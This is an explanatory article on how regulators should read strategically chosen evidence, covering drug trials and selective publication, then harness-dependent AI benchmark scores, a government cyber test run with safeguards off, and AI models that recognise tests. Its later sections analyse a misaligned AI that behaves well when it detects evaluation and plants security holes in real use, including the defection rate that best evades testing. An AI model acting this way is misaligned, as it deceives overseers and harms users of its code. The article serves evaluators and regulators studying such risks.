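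| Approval standard | Company gives up at | Share of all drugs approved | Share of good drugs approved | Regulator's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 83% | 0 |
| 60% | 13% | 36% | 72% | 0.07 |
| 72% | 17% | 23% | 55% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 22% | 14% | 38% | 0.09 |
| 90% | never starts | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The 50% standard is the median rule, and it again leaves the regulator with no net benefit. The regulator does best with a standard of about 72%. When tests were free, the developer produced better evidence to meet a stricter standard, but here it produces none at all if the standard is 90%.

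A regulator that cannot commit to a standard does no better in this example. Because it loses nothing by waiting, it always asks for more research, and a company that foresees this never starts. Henry and Ottaviani prove more generally that both sides gain if the regulator commits to a lower standard than it would otherwise insist on.

The results on total welfare are less favourable to regulators. Raising the standard from 50% to 72% reduces the company's expected profit, after research costs, from 35% to 8% of the value of an approval. If an approval is worth more than about 0.38 to the company on the regulator's scale, the company loses more than the regulator gains. Henry and Ottaviani find that the single take-it-or-leave-it application gives the highest total welfare when research is sufficiently costly. When research is free and delay does no harm, a regulator that commits to a standard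 achieves the ideal result, with no errors of either kind. The result for costly research depends on counting company profits equally with benefits to patients, which a health regulator might well refuse to do.

A regulator that counts research costs may have reason to be stricter, because some trials cost more than their results are worth to society. It can even block such trials. Henry and Ottaviani cite figures showing that the FDA put 8.9% of 1,410 applications to begin human testing on hold in 2013, and later let about half of the held applications go ahead.

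### Why a company with a useless drug stays out

In the cases so far, the company knew no more than the regulator. In Tetenov (2014), *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, the company already knows whether its drug works. A company with a useless drug won't run a trial if its chance of passing, multiplied by the profit from approval, is less than the cost of the trial. If a trial costs $50 million and approval brings a profit of $1 billion, the company won't run the trial when its chance of passing is below 5%.

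Deterrence offers a reason for the significance thresholds that regulators use. A 5% significance level means that a useless drug has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. Kennedy-Shaffer (2017), in *When the Alpha is the Omega*, calls this level the cornerstone of FDA decision-making, though critics often call it arbitrary. The harm of mistakes alone can hardly justify it. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, calculates that the regulator would have to consider wrong approvals 19 times as bad as wrong refusals, or 102 times if the size of each mistake also counts. Weighting wrong approvals three times as heavily would justify only a 34% level. Deterrence can justify strict levels without such lopsided weights, but the right level varies with cost and profit. Tetenov estimates that it is about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large final stage of testing.

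A significance threshold also limits which tests the company can use, while a threshold on the regulator's belief does not. In the example of 100 AI models, the developer's best test passed 43% of the unsafe ones. If the regulator accepted only tests that pass at most 5% of unsafe models, and every safe model passed, a model that passed would have about a 90% chance of being safe instead of 50%.

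The threshold can't guarantee any particular level of belief that a drug works, though. If only one drug in 100 worked, a pass on the same test would mean about a 17% chance that the drug worked. Tetenov answers that companies with useless drugs won't apply, so the regulator can set the threshold without estimating how many such drugs exist.

### When profits are too large for the threshold

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show how a fixed approval threshold can fail. In their example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

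Bates and colleagues also calculate what a company could expect from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming total trial costs of $50 million:

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials out of two | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
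| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One successful trial out of two | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The FDA usually requires two successful trials, which deters companies from bluffing except with the most profitable drugs. It rarely applies the loosest version of this requirement, but it did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed.

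These figures probably overstate the temptation. The Cancer Letter's *Reviews of Prasad's* responds to similar arithmetic by pointing out that a useless drug must first get through earlier trials. In its example, a company starts with 400 ineffective drugs and spends $1.8 billion on the 360 that fail in Phase II. It then spends $880 million on Phase III trials of the other 40, and one reaches the market. That drug would have to earn about $2.7 billion just to cover the trials. The FDA also sees laboratory data, early clinical results and full details of each trial, so a lucky result in the main comparison may not be enough for approval.

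Bates and colleagues propose a contract that would deter bluffing however large the potential profit. The company pays for the trial and receives a licence that caps its earnings, with the cap depending on the strength of the evidence. The regulator allows any schedule of caps under which a useless drug would earn no more, on average, than the trial costs. The cap divided by the trial cost is an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the drug is useless.

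If the company can choose any of these schedules and wants the highest expected profit, it picks an all-or-nothing licence with a significance level equal to the trial cost divided by the maximum profit. This is the same as Tetenov's threshold, but here the company chooses it. The FDA does not cap profits, so the contract would need a new kind of licence.

A useless drug can have more than a 5% chance of passing an ordinary 5% test if the company can keep adding patients and stop whenever the result looks good. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to cover this case. It uses a running measure of evidence that, for a useless drug, has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the trial lasts. For a $50 million trial, the regulator could offer a licence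 worth $250 million if the measure reaches 10 and another $500 million if it reaches 20. A useless drug would earn at most $25 million on average from each, so the company could not expect to profit from testing one, whenever it chose to stop.

### Reporting the best of five trials

All these arrangements depend on the regulator knowing how many trials the company ran. Suppose a test passes 10% of bad products. If the company runs it five times independently and reports only the best result, 41% of bad products will pass (1 − 0.9⁵).

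If 30% of products are good, a pass on a single run means a 79% chance that the product is good, but a pass on the best of five runs means only a 51% chance. A regulator that knows about all five runs can work this out and refuse the product if 51% is too low, but one that thinks there was only one run will believe the chance is 79%. A company could instead openly choose a single test that passes 41% of bad products and almost every good one. This test would have the same error rates as taking the best of five runs, but the regulator would know how little a pass meant.

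A regulator that judges many products might notice that more pass than expected. It would expect about 34% to pass on a single run, but about 59% would pass if each result were the best of five runs. It can't make this comparison with only one product.

Tetenov's threshold can still work when a company hides repeated trials, because each new trial costs the same and has the same chance of success. If one $50 million trial with a 5% chance of a $1 billion profit isn't worth running, neither is a second after the first fails. But searching the data from one trial costs almost nothing. If the company measured 20 independent outcomes and could report any one of them as the main result, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of at least one success at the 5% level.

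In principle, a regulator can allow for selective reporting it can't see, but people may not manage this in practice. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which participants playing researchers could choose their sample strategically. They behaved as theory predicted, but participants playing evaluators did not. Those playing researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

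### Antidepressants in FDA files and in journals

Researchers can use the FDA's files to measure selective reporting, because companies seeking approval must give the agency the results of all their Phase II and Phase III trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with journal articles for 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, and journals published all but one of those, according to the review *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. About 31% of all the trials never appeared in a journal, and 94% of those that did looked positive.

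*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. It counted a trial as transparently reported if a journal article agreed with the FDA's conclusion about it.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in FDA files | 74 | 30 |
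| Negative trials reported transparently | 11% | 47% (7 of 15) |
| Exaggeration of the drug's effect in journals | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The last row is in standard deviations of patients' scores. For the newer drugs, the average benefit over placebo was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in journals, so readers of the journals saw an effect about a fifth too large. All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs were transparently reported.

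The FDA's files on the newer drug vilazodone contained two positive trials and five negative ones. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals, so a doctor who relied on journals would have seen only positive results.

FDA saw all seven vilazodone trials, but full disclosure helps only if the approval rule takes the failures into account. Suppose a regulator requires two successes and ignores failures, and each trial of a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of success. The chance of two successes in two trials is 0.0625%, but the chance of at least two in seven trials is about 1.2%, or 19 times as high. FDA has the discretion to weigh failed trials. Vilazodone's record doesn't show that the drug is useless, because trials of effective drugs can fail too.

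### The case for trial registers

A public register lists each trial before anyone knows its results. Outsiders can see how many trials to ask about and which outcome each was meant to test, so a company can't quietly run five trials and present one, or pick its main outcome afterwards. Like the publication terms in an AI evaluator's contract, the register helps determine which results outsiders can learn about.

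Henry and Ottaviani note that their results still hold if the company sees the evidence first and chooses whether to disclose it, provided the company cannot forge results and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. The regulator can then treat missing results as unfavourable.

Registration requirements took effect in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. These rules may explain why antidepressant reporting improved, but four drugs are too few to confirm this. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which might have made them easier to publish.

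None of vilazodone's five unpublished trials has a registry number in Turner and colleagues' list. However, two negative trials of desvenlafaxine, another of the newer drugs, were registered, and an article covering both still reported statistically significant results. Registration makes such a discrepancy easier to find, but someone still has to look for it.

Registered results may also be selective. In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani examined results that sponsors had reported to the US register, ClinicalTrials.gov. They found no general excess of results that only just reached significance, but they did find a jump at the 5% threshold in Phase III results from small companies.

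### When hidden testing helps both sides

A register can also discourage a company from running a trial at all. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that this effect can be strong enough to leave both the company and the regulator worse off. Its main application is to drugs already on the market, which the regulator must decide whether to withdraw. The company and the regulator would agree if they knew whether a drug was safe, but the company is willing to keep selling at a lower probability of safety than the regulator would accept.

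Suppose 70 of 100 such drugs are safe, and the regulator withdraws a drug if the chance that it is safe is below 70%. Companies could run one more study of each drug, at no cost, with these results:

| Result of the study | Safe drugs | Unsafe drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Proves the drug safe | 56 | 0 |
| Proves the drug dangerous | 0 | 15 |
| Inconclusive | 14 | 15 |

Without the study, all 100 drugs stay on sale. If the regulator sees the study, it withdraws the 15 drugs that are proved dangerous and also the 29 with inconclusive results, because only 48% of the inconclusive group are safe. Suppose a company gains 9 points for each safe drug it keeps selling and loses 1 point for each unsafe one, because of lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Over the 100 drugs, companies score 600 points without the study and 504 with it, so they don't run it.

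If the study is private, the companies run it. They withdraw the 15 drugs it proves dangerous, say nothing about the rest, and score 615. Of the 85 drugs still on sale, 82% are safe, so the regulator has no reason to withdraw them. The companies are better off, and there are 15 fewer dangerous drugs on the market.

This result depends on several conditions:

- The regulator must be willing to leave the drug on sale without further evidence. Otherwise the company has good reason to run the study even in public.
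- The conflict of interest must be large. If each unsafe drug costs the company 6 points instead of 1, it scores 504 with a public study and 450 without one, so it runs the study anyway. Secrecy then only allows it to keep the 15 unsafe drugs with inconclusive results on sale.
- The company must still care about safety. If unsafe drugs cost it nothing, it has no reason to withdraw them, whatever a private study finds.
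- The study must leave some uncertainty. If it always gave a clear answer, the two sides would have nothing to disagree about.

Even when all these conditions hold, the regulator does better with partial secrecy than with complete secrecy. Herresthal calculates that, in this example, a company will still run the study if the regulator's chance of discovering the result is at most about 13.5%. The regulator can then withdraw the drug if it discovers that the result was inconclusive.

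The argument for secrecy is weaker before a drug is first approved, because the regulator usually starts out unwilling to approve and the company has to produce evidence anyway. Herresthal finds exceptions when evidence builds up gradually, because a company may stop a public trial as soon as the results are just good enough. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, shows that both sides can also gain from hidden testing in an approval decision where the company may report any selection of its results, but again only if the regulator initially favours approval.

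A regulator that could require the extra study and see its results would not need secrecy. But Herresthal notes that companies often fail to carry out the studies regulators request after approval, or to release all their findings, and that critics say regulators lack the power to make them do either.

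## AI tests whose results depend on the set-up

AI evaluators have no agreed standard for testing a model like the one that drug companies and regulators broadly share for clinical trials. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model in defensible ways and get very different scores. Three results from late 2026 show how large the difference can be. Two come from tests of general ability and the third from a test of a dangerous ability.

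### Two scores on the same puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a special set-up. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to the test organizer's figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

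The two set-ups use different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

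ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort each. The scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. ARC Prize publishes both sets because the standard harness compares all companies' models under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

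OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness understated its models' abilities. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the low scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzled OpenAI's researchers. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels.

The higher score from the adapted harness pleases customers, but it should make a regulator that fears what a very capable model could do less confident that the model is safe. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% score near the top, which suggests that the company was thinking of customers.

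### Right once or right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try.

The researchers then applied a much tougher standard. To pass a group, a model had to get 16 out of 16 answers right, four for each of the four variants. The same five models passed 86% of groups on average.

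| Model | Correct on one try | Correct all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, it would have passed only about 70% of groups. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. A single-try average doesn't show whether a model always fails the same few questions or makes mistakes at random.

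Reasoning effort can reverse the ranking of two models. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the tougher standard fell by 18 to 20 points, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 2.5, so the older model became the more reliable one.

If a regulator wants to know whether a model can handle prescriptions without errors, requiring consistency makes it less confident that the model is safe. The choice of questions has the same effect. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so their scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

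Requiring consistent success in a test for a dangerous ability makes a model look safer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. An attacker may need only one success. If the evaluator had counted the ability as present only when all ten attempts succeeded, the model would have appeared to lack it.

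### A break-in with the safeguards off

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran that test in the spring of 2026 and then built harder ones. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest so far, Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models had to break into without human help. Unlike the earlier network, it had no weak route planted for them to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never got in.

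The test made success more likely than it would be for someone using the public model against a real company. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse or limit help with hacking, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no login details. A regulator that overlooked these conditions would underestimate the safety of the public model.

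Other features made success less likely. The models had no internet access, and the institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Nobody knows how large most of these effects are, but the next version of the test will measure one of them by starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

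A regulator that wants to know what ordinary users can do with a model needs a test with the safeguards on. If it is worried that thieves will copy the model and remove the safeguards, it needs a test without them.

None of the three reports shows an intent to persuade. ARC Prize published both scores, *Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers, ranked two OpenAI models above Google's best, and the institute disclosed its own mistake. But a developer that wanted to persuade a regulator would have the same choices.

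### Six choices an evaluator controls

An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability such as hacking has to make at least six choices:

| Choice | Makes the model look safer | Makes the model look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Well-defended targets | Weakly defended targets |
| Number of tries | Must succeed every time | Must succeed at least once |
| Tools | No internet access | Internet access and hacking software |
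| Effort to draw out ability | Short runs in a basic harness | Long runs in a harness built for the model |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Pass mark | Only a complete break-in counts | Partial progress counts |

The choice of tasks alone can greatly change a test's result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on one set of hacking challenges was 63% for those labelled Easy, 30% for Medium, 39% for Hard and zero for Elite. On another set, of narrower tasks, the model solved 20 of 22 (91%) at least once. An evaluator could truthfully report a result as low as 0% or as high as 91%, depending on the tasks chosen.

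Evaluators can also have good reasons to change their own earlier choices. In another exercise, with seven models and 122 runs, the AI Security Institute allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. The pass mark matters just as much. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the spring test. This is a failure if only a complete break-in counts, but a serious warning if partial progress counts too.

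A regulator that knows a test's settings will take them into account. If a model fails to break into a well-defended network, the regulator learns little about whether the model could break into a weak one. So, like the prosecutor, a developer gains nothing from a test so easy to pass that passing reassures no one.

### Why a developer might avoid the easiest test

Suppose a model's safety level is 1, 2 or 3, with 3 the safest, and the regulator's prior probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. It approves a model if the median of its belief is 3, which requires at least an even chance of level 3. The developer has three tests to choose from. (All these numbers are invented.)

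| Test | Pass rates at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of a pass | Chance of level 3 after a pass | Approved | Approved but below level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5, 0.9, 1 | 81% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Intermediate | 0.1, 0.65, 1 | 59% | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| Strict | 0.05, 0.4, 0.95 | 46% | 62% | 46% | 17.5% |

For the intermediate test, the chance of a pass is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.59. Models at level 3 account for 0.30 of that, just over half, so the median after a pass is 3 and the regulator approves. With the lenient test, so many models at levels 1 and 2 pass that the median is only 2, and the regulator never approves a model.

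The approval formula for quantile rules gives a limit of 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The intermediate test comes within one percentage point of this limit, so a developer with only three tests can do almost as well as one that could design any test. The intermediate test also raises the average posterior median to 2.18, compared with 1.92 for the strict test and 1.81 for the lenient one. The average posterior mean is 2 for all three.

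A developer that has only the lenient test can still get close to the limit if it can choose how many times in a row the model must pass. If the tries are independent, three passes give a 48% chance of level 3, and the regulator refuses. Four passes raise the chance to 52%, and 58% of models pass all four, so the developer would choose four. Real tries are not fully independent, as the repeated mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* show. If each model either always passed the lenient test or always failed it, repeating the test would not change the result.

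The regulator would prefer the strict test. If it scores 1 for approving a model at level 3 and −1 for approving one at any other level, it averages 0.11 with the strict test and 0.01 with the intermediate one. It could get the strict test by requiring a 60% chance of level 3, because a pass on the intermediate test would then not be enough for approval.

### When the developer already knows how the test will go

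The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows no more about its model than the regulator does. In practice, a developer can often run a test privately before anyone else does. By July 2026, for example, OpenAI knew from its own runs which ARC-AGI-3 harness suited its models.

If a developer has a good idea of what a test will show, its choice of test is itself evidence about the model. Economists call such a developer an informed sender. Eduardo Perez-Richet studied informed senders in 2014, as did Frédéric Koessler and Vasiliki Skreta in *Informed Information Design* (2023).

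In the three-level example, suppose each developer knows its model's level and chooses between the strict and intermediate tests. The intermediate test raises the chance of a pass from 95% to 100% for a model at level 3, from 40% to 65% at level 2, and from 5% to 10% at level 1. Developers of less safe models have proportionally more to gain from the easier test, so the regulator has reason to be suspicious of anyone who picks it.

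Suppose the regulator thinks that 80% of developers with level 3 models choose the strict test, but only 30% of the others do. After a pass on the intermediate test, the regulator then puts the chance of level 3 at 23%, down from 51%, and refuses the model.

If developers expect the regulator to refuse any model submitted with the easier test, they will all choose the strict one. This could help a regulator that struggles to stick to a strict standard. Refusing is easy when the developer's choice of the easier test has already convinced the regulator that the model probably isn't at level 3.

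The opposite pattern, in which every developer chooses the intermediate test, is just as stable. The regulator then learns nothing from the choice of test and approves the 59% of models that pass. Developers with level 3 models always pass, so they have no reason to switch to the strict test. The regulator may therefore need to announce in advance which test it expects.

Regulators can also draw conclusions from a missing test result. If a developer reports no result for a well-known test it could easily have run, it may have expected a bad one. But the reason is often innocent. Running GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each combination of harness and reasoning effort, which a small developer might not want to spend. The AI Security Institute has not yet tried other companies' models on Zero Energy, so regulators can't infer anything about a Google model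 from its lack of a score. Before treating a missing result as a bad sign, the regulator needs to know that the developer could have run the test and chose not to. It also needs to know how many tests the developer ran, because a developer could report only the best of several, as drug companies have done.

### Making developers state their assumptions

No AI regulator has a table like the one in the example, with pass rates at each safety level. Nobody knows, for instance, how often a model that fails to break into Zero Energy could still do serious damage elsewhere. Evaluators have to rely on assumptions, which they often don't state.

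Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them. They identify three that developers need in order to argue from test results that an existing model is safe:

- The evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous thing the task stands for.
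- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

To treat GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy as evidence that the model can't do serious damage by hacking, a developer would have to assume that serious damage requires breaking into a well-defended network. That is false if hospitals or small companies have weak defences. The developer would also have to assume that more time or better prompting wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 gives reason to doubt this, since changing two settings tripled the same model's score.

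GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes prove that it can break into this network under these conditions, however well or badly the institute drew out its ability. These assumptions matter mainly when a developer wants to use a failure as evidence of safety.

Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions behind such predictions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for evaluators to catch them before the dangerous ability develops. They say nobody can currently justify this assumption, because no method exists for predicting how large the gap between the warning signs and the ability will be, or whether there will be one.

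They are more hopeful about tests for misuse of existing models, because evaluators can give themselves advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. This gives evaluators a fair chance of finding what a malicious user could find. They don't know how anyone could justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because the model might find a way to cause harm that no human has thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

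Under the proposal, independent experts would review each developer's assumptions. Development would have to stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger, or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions. Developers could withhold details that might help an attacker.

A developer could still shape the regulator's belief even if the assumptions were published. It could openly declare that the intermediate test passes 65% of models at level 2, and the regulator would still approve 59% of all models. The proposal would limit this influence only by letting reviewers reject a test whose assumptions are too weak, which is similar to requiring more confidence before approval.

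Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified today. If they are right, applying their rule strictly could halt the development of advanced AI even if no test found a problem. People who think the risks are serious enough to justify a halt may accept this. A regulator that won't accept a halt will have to accept weaker justifications, and developers will then regain some of their freedom to choose convenient tests.

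A more modest rule could require developers to disclose their settings for all six choices and report results under at least one reasonable alternative. ARC Prize already does something similar by publishing scores from both harnesses. For a hacking test, the developer might have to report results with safeguards on and off, or with a short and a long time limit. The regulator would then see how much the result depends on the set-up, even if it didn't know which set-up best predicts real harm.

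## AI models that can tell they are being tested

An evaluator can disclose every setting of a test and still learn little from it if the model behaves better in tests than in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode.

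Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected emissions tests, but similar behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues cite, researchers bred digital organisms and checked them during certain episodes to weed out those that multiplied fast. The organisms evolved to multiply fast except during those episodes.

Language models now often recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. An unsafe model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test gets the same result as a safe one. Test recognition can therefore pool very unsafe models with very safe ones, even if neither the developer nor the evaluator knows about it.

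### How recognition weakens a pass

Suppose 70% of models are safe and always pass a behavioural test. Another 20% are openly unsafe and always fail. The remaining 10% are unsafe but recognise the test with probability r, in which case they behave well and pass. Otherwise they misbehave and fail.

A share 0.7 + 0.1r of all models then pass, so the chance that a passing model is unsafe is 0.1r/(0.7 + 0.1r).

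| Chance of recognition, r | Models that pass | Chance that a passing model is unsafe | Median rule | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% | approves | approves |
| 0.2 | 72% | 2.8% | approves | approves |
| 0.5 | 75% | 6.7% | approves | refuses |
| 1 | 80% | 12.5% | approves | refuses |

Under the median rule, the regulator approves every passing model, whatever r is and however much harm the hidden unsafe models could do. The regulator would approve every model even without a test, since 70% of models are safe.

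A regulator that accepts at most a 5% chance that a model is unsafe can approve models only if r is at most about 0.37. Above that, it refuses every model, including the safe ones. This is a drawback, but unlike a median rule, it gives developers a reason to pay for tests that their models can't recognise.

The regulator won't know r exactly, but it needs only an average estimate to judge a single model. If it thinks r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, a model that passes has a 6.7% chance of being unsafe, the same as if the regulator knew r was 0.5.

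Running more tests can help. If a hidden unsafe model recognises each test independently with probability 0.9, it has about a 35% chance of recognising all ten tests. The chance that a model passing all ten is unsafe is then 4.7%, just low enough to meet the 5% rule. But if every test contains the same clue, a model that recognises one will recognise them all, so the other nine tests add no evidence.

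Throwing out the tests that a model recognised may not help evaluators, because safe models recognise tests too. Suppose every model recognises every test, and evaluators notice this half the time. If they throw out those results, they lose half of the safe models and half of the hidden unsafe ones, so the chance that a remaining model is unsafe is still 12.5%. Evaluators need to know what the model does when it doesn't recognise the test.

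### A game between an evaluator and an AI

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what passing a test means when the AI acts strategically, or as if it did. In their game, an evaluator tests one copy of an AI that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues objectives its developers don't want. The copy either complies or defects. The evaluator sees the result and decides whether to deploy the AI. If the evaluator deploys it, a second copy acts in the real world.

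The evaluator and the AI both score 0 if the evaluator doesn't deploy the AI. If the evaluator does deploy it, a misaligned AI scores 1 for taking the action it prefers, and the evaluator scores 1 or −1 depending on what the AI does. The outcome depends heavily on what the AI can observe. An AI that can't distinguish the test from real use has to follow the same strategy in both. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because the AI can't remember whether it has already been tested.

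In their main example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The AI complies by writing secure code and defects by writing code with a security hole. The prior chance of misalignment is 50%, and the company deploys the AI only if it never defects in a test. The table shows what their model implies under three assumptions:

| Assumption about a misaligned AI | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Security holes if a misaligned AI passes |
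|---|---|---|---|
| Defects 1% of the time, whatever happens | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Strategic, can't distinguish tests from use | 37% | 27% | 10 |

In the first row, a pass is almost proof of safety, because an AI that defects 1% of the time is very unlikely to get through 1,000 tests without defecting. In the second row, a pass gives no evidence about alignment.

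In the third case, the AI has to choose a single probability p of defecting. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ and then defects in a share p of real uses, so it does best when it maximizes (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p, which happens at p = 1/1,001. The tests then catch the AI 63% of the time, and if it gets through, it rarely defects.

In all three cases, a regulator using a median rule approves the AI after it passes, even though the average number of security holes in the second case is 5,000. A regulator using a 5% rule refuses it in the second and third cases, although the average damage in the third is only about 2.7 holes. A regulator that looks only at the chance of misalignment does not account for how unrecognisable tests restrain a misaligned AI.

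This restraint can disappear if the AI sometimes knows for certain that it is in real use. Suppose tests never give themselves away, but 1% of real uses contain something that could not appear in a test. A misaligned AI then does best by complying whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. It passes every test and still writes about 100 security holes, and the company can't catch it by adding more tests. Besides making tests realistic, evaluators have to look for features of real use that their tests lack, or limit real use to situations the tests cover.

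The reverse case is less worrying. If tests often contain clues that they are tests, but real use contains no clues that it is real, an AI that sees no clues will conclude that it is probably in real use and may defect. Sometimes it will actually be in a test, so running more tests can help catch this.

A developer may use test results in a safety case, a structured argument that its system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. The game implies that the developer should state whether it assumes that the AI acts strategically, that the AI can recognise tests, and that evaluators would notice any harm the AI did. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would require developers to publish and defend such assumptions. Success on a test of ability is still evidence of that ability, even if the model recognised the test.

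Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking their numbers literally. In the third case, a larger set of tests seems to reduce the harm to any level the company chooses, but only because they assume that evaluators notice every defection and that the AI never identifies real use. They also think the evidence is far from conclusive that testing will be useless for superintelligent AI and will create a false sense of safety.

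### The AI as the persuader

The AI in this game can influence the evaluator only through its behaviour. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) instead give the AI the prosecutor's role in Bayesian persuasion and ask how much a human can still learn from it.

In the model, the AI observes n facts, each of which is 0 or 1. It commits to a rule for what to reveal, and the human knows the rule. The human then guesses the value of each fact and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point whenever the human guesses 1, even if the guess is wrong.

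Suppose the facts are whether each of ten parts of a system is safe, and each part has a 30% chance of being safe. Without help, the human guesses "unsafe" every time and gets 7 right on average. If the parts are independent, the AI does best by treating each one as the prosecutor treats a defendant. The human then guesses "safe" for 6 parts on average but still gets only 7 right on average. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the facts are independent, the human never gains from an AI that persuades optimally.

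The human can end up better off when facts are related, because information about one fact also reveals something about the others, so the AI can't always mislead the human about each one separately. Yachbes and Tardos's main result is that the human's average score is at most (n + R)/2, where n is a perfect score and R is the human's score without help. The AI's information therefore closes at most half the gap between R and n. In the example, the limit is 8.5.

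Since R is at least n/2, the limit is never more than 1.5 times R. The largest gain Yachbes and Tardos demonstrate comes from an example with six related facts, where the human scores 39/31 (about 1.26) times as much as without help.

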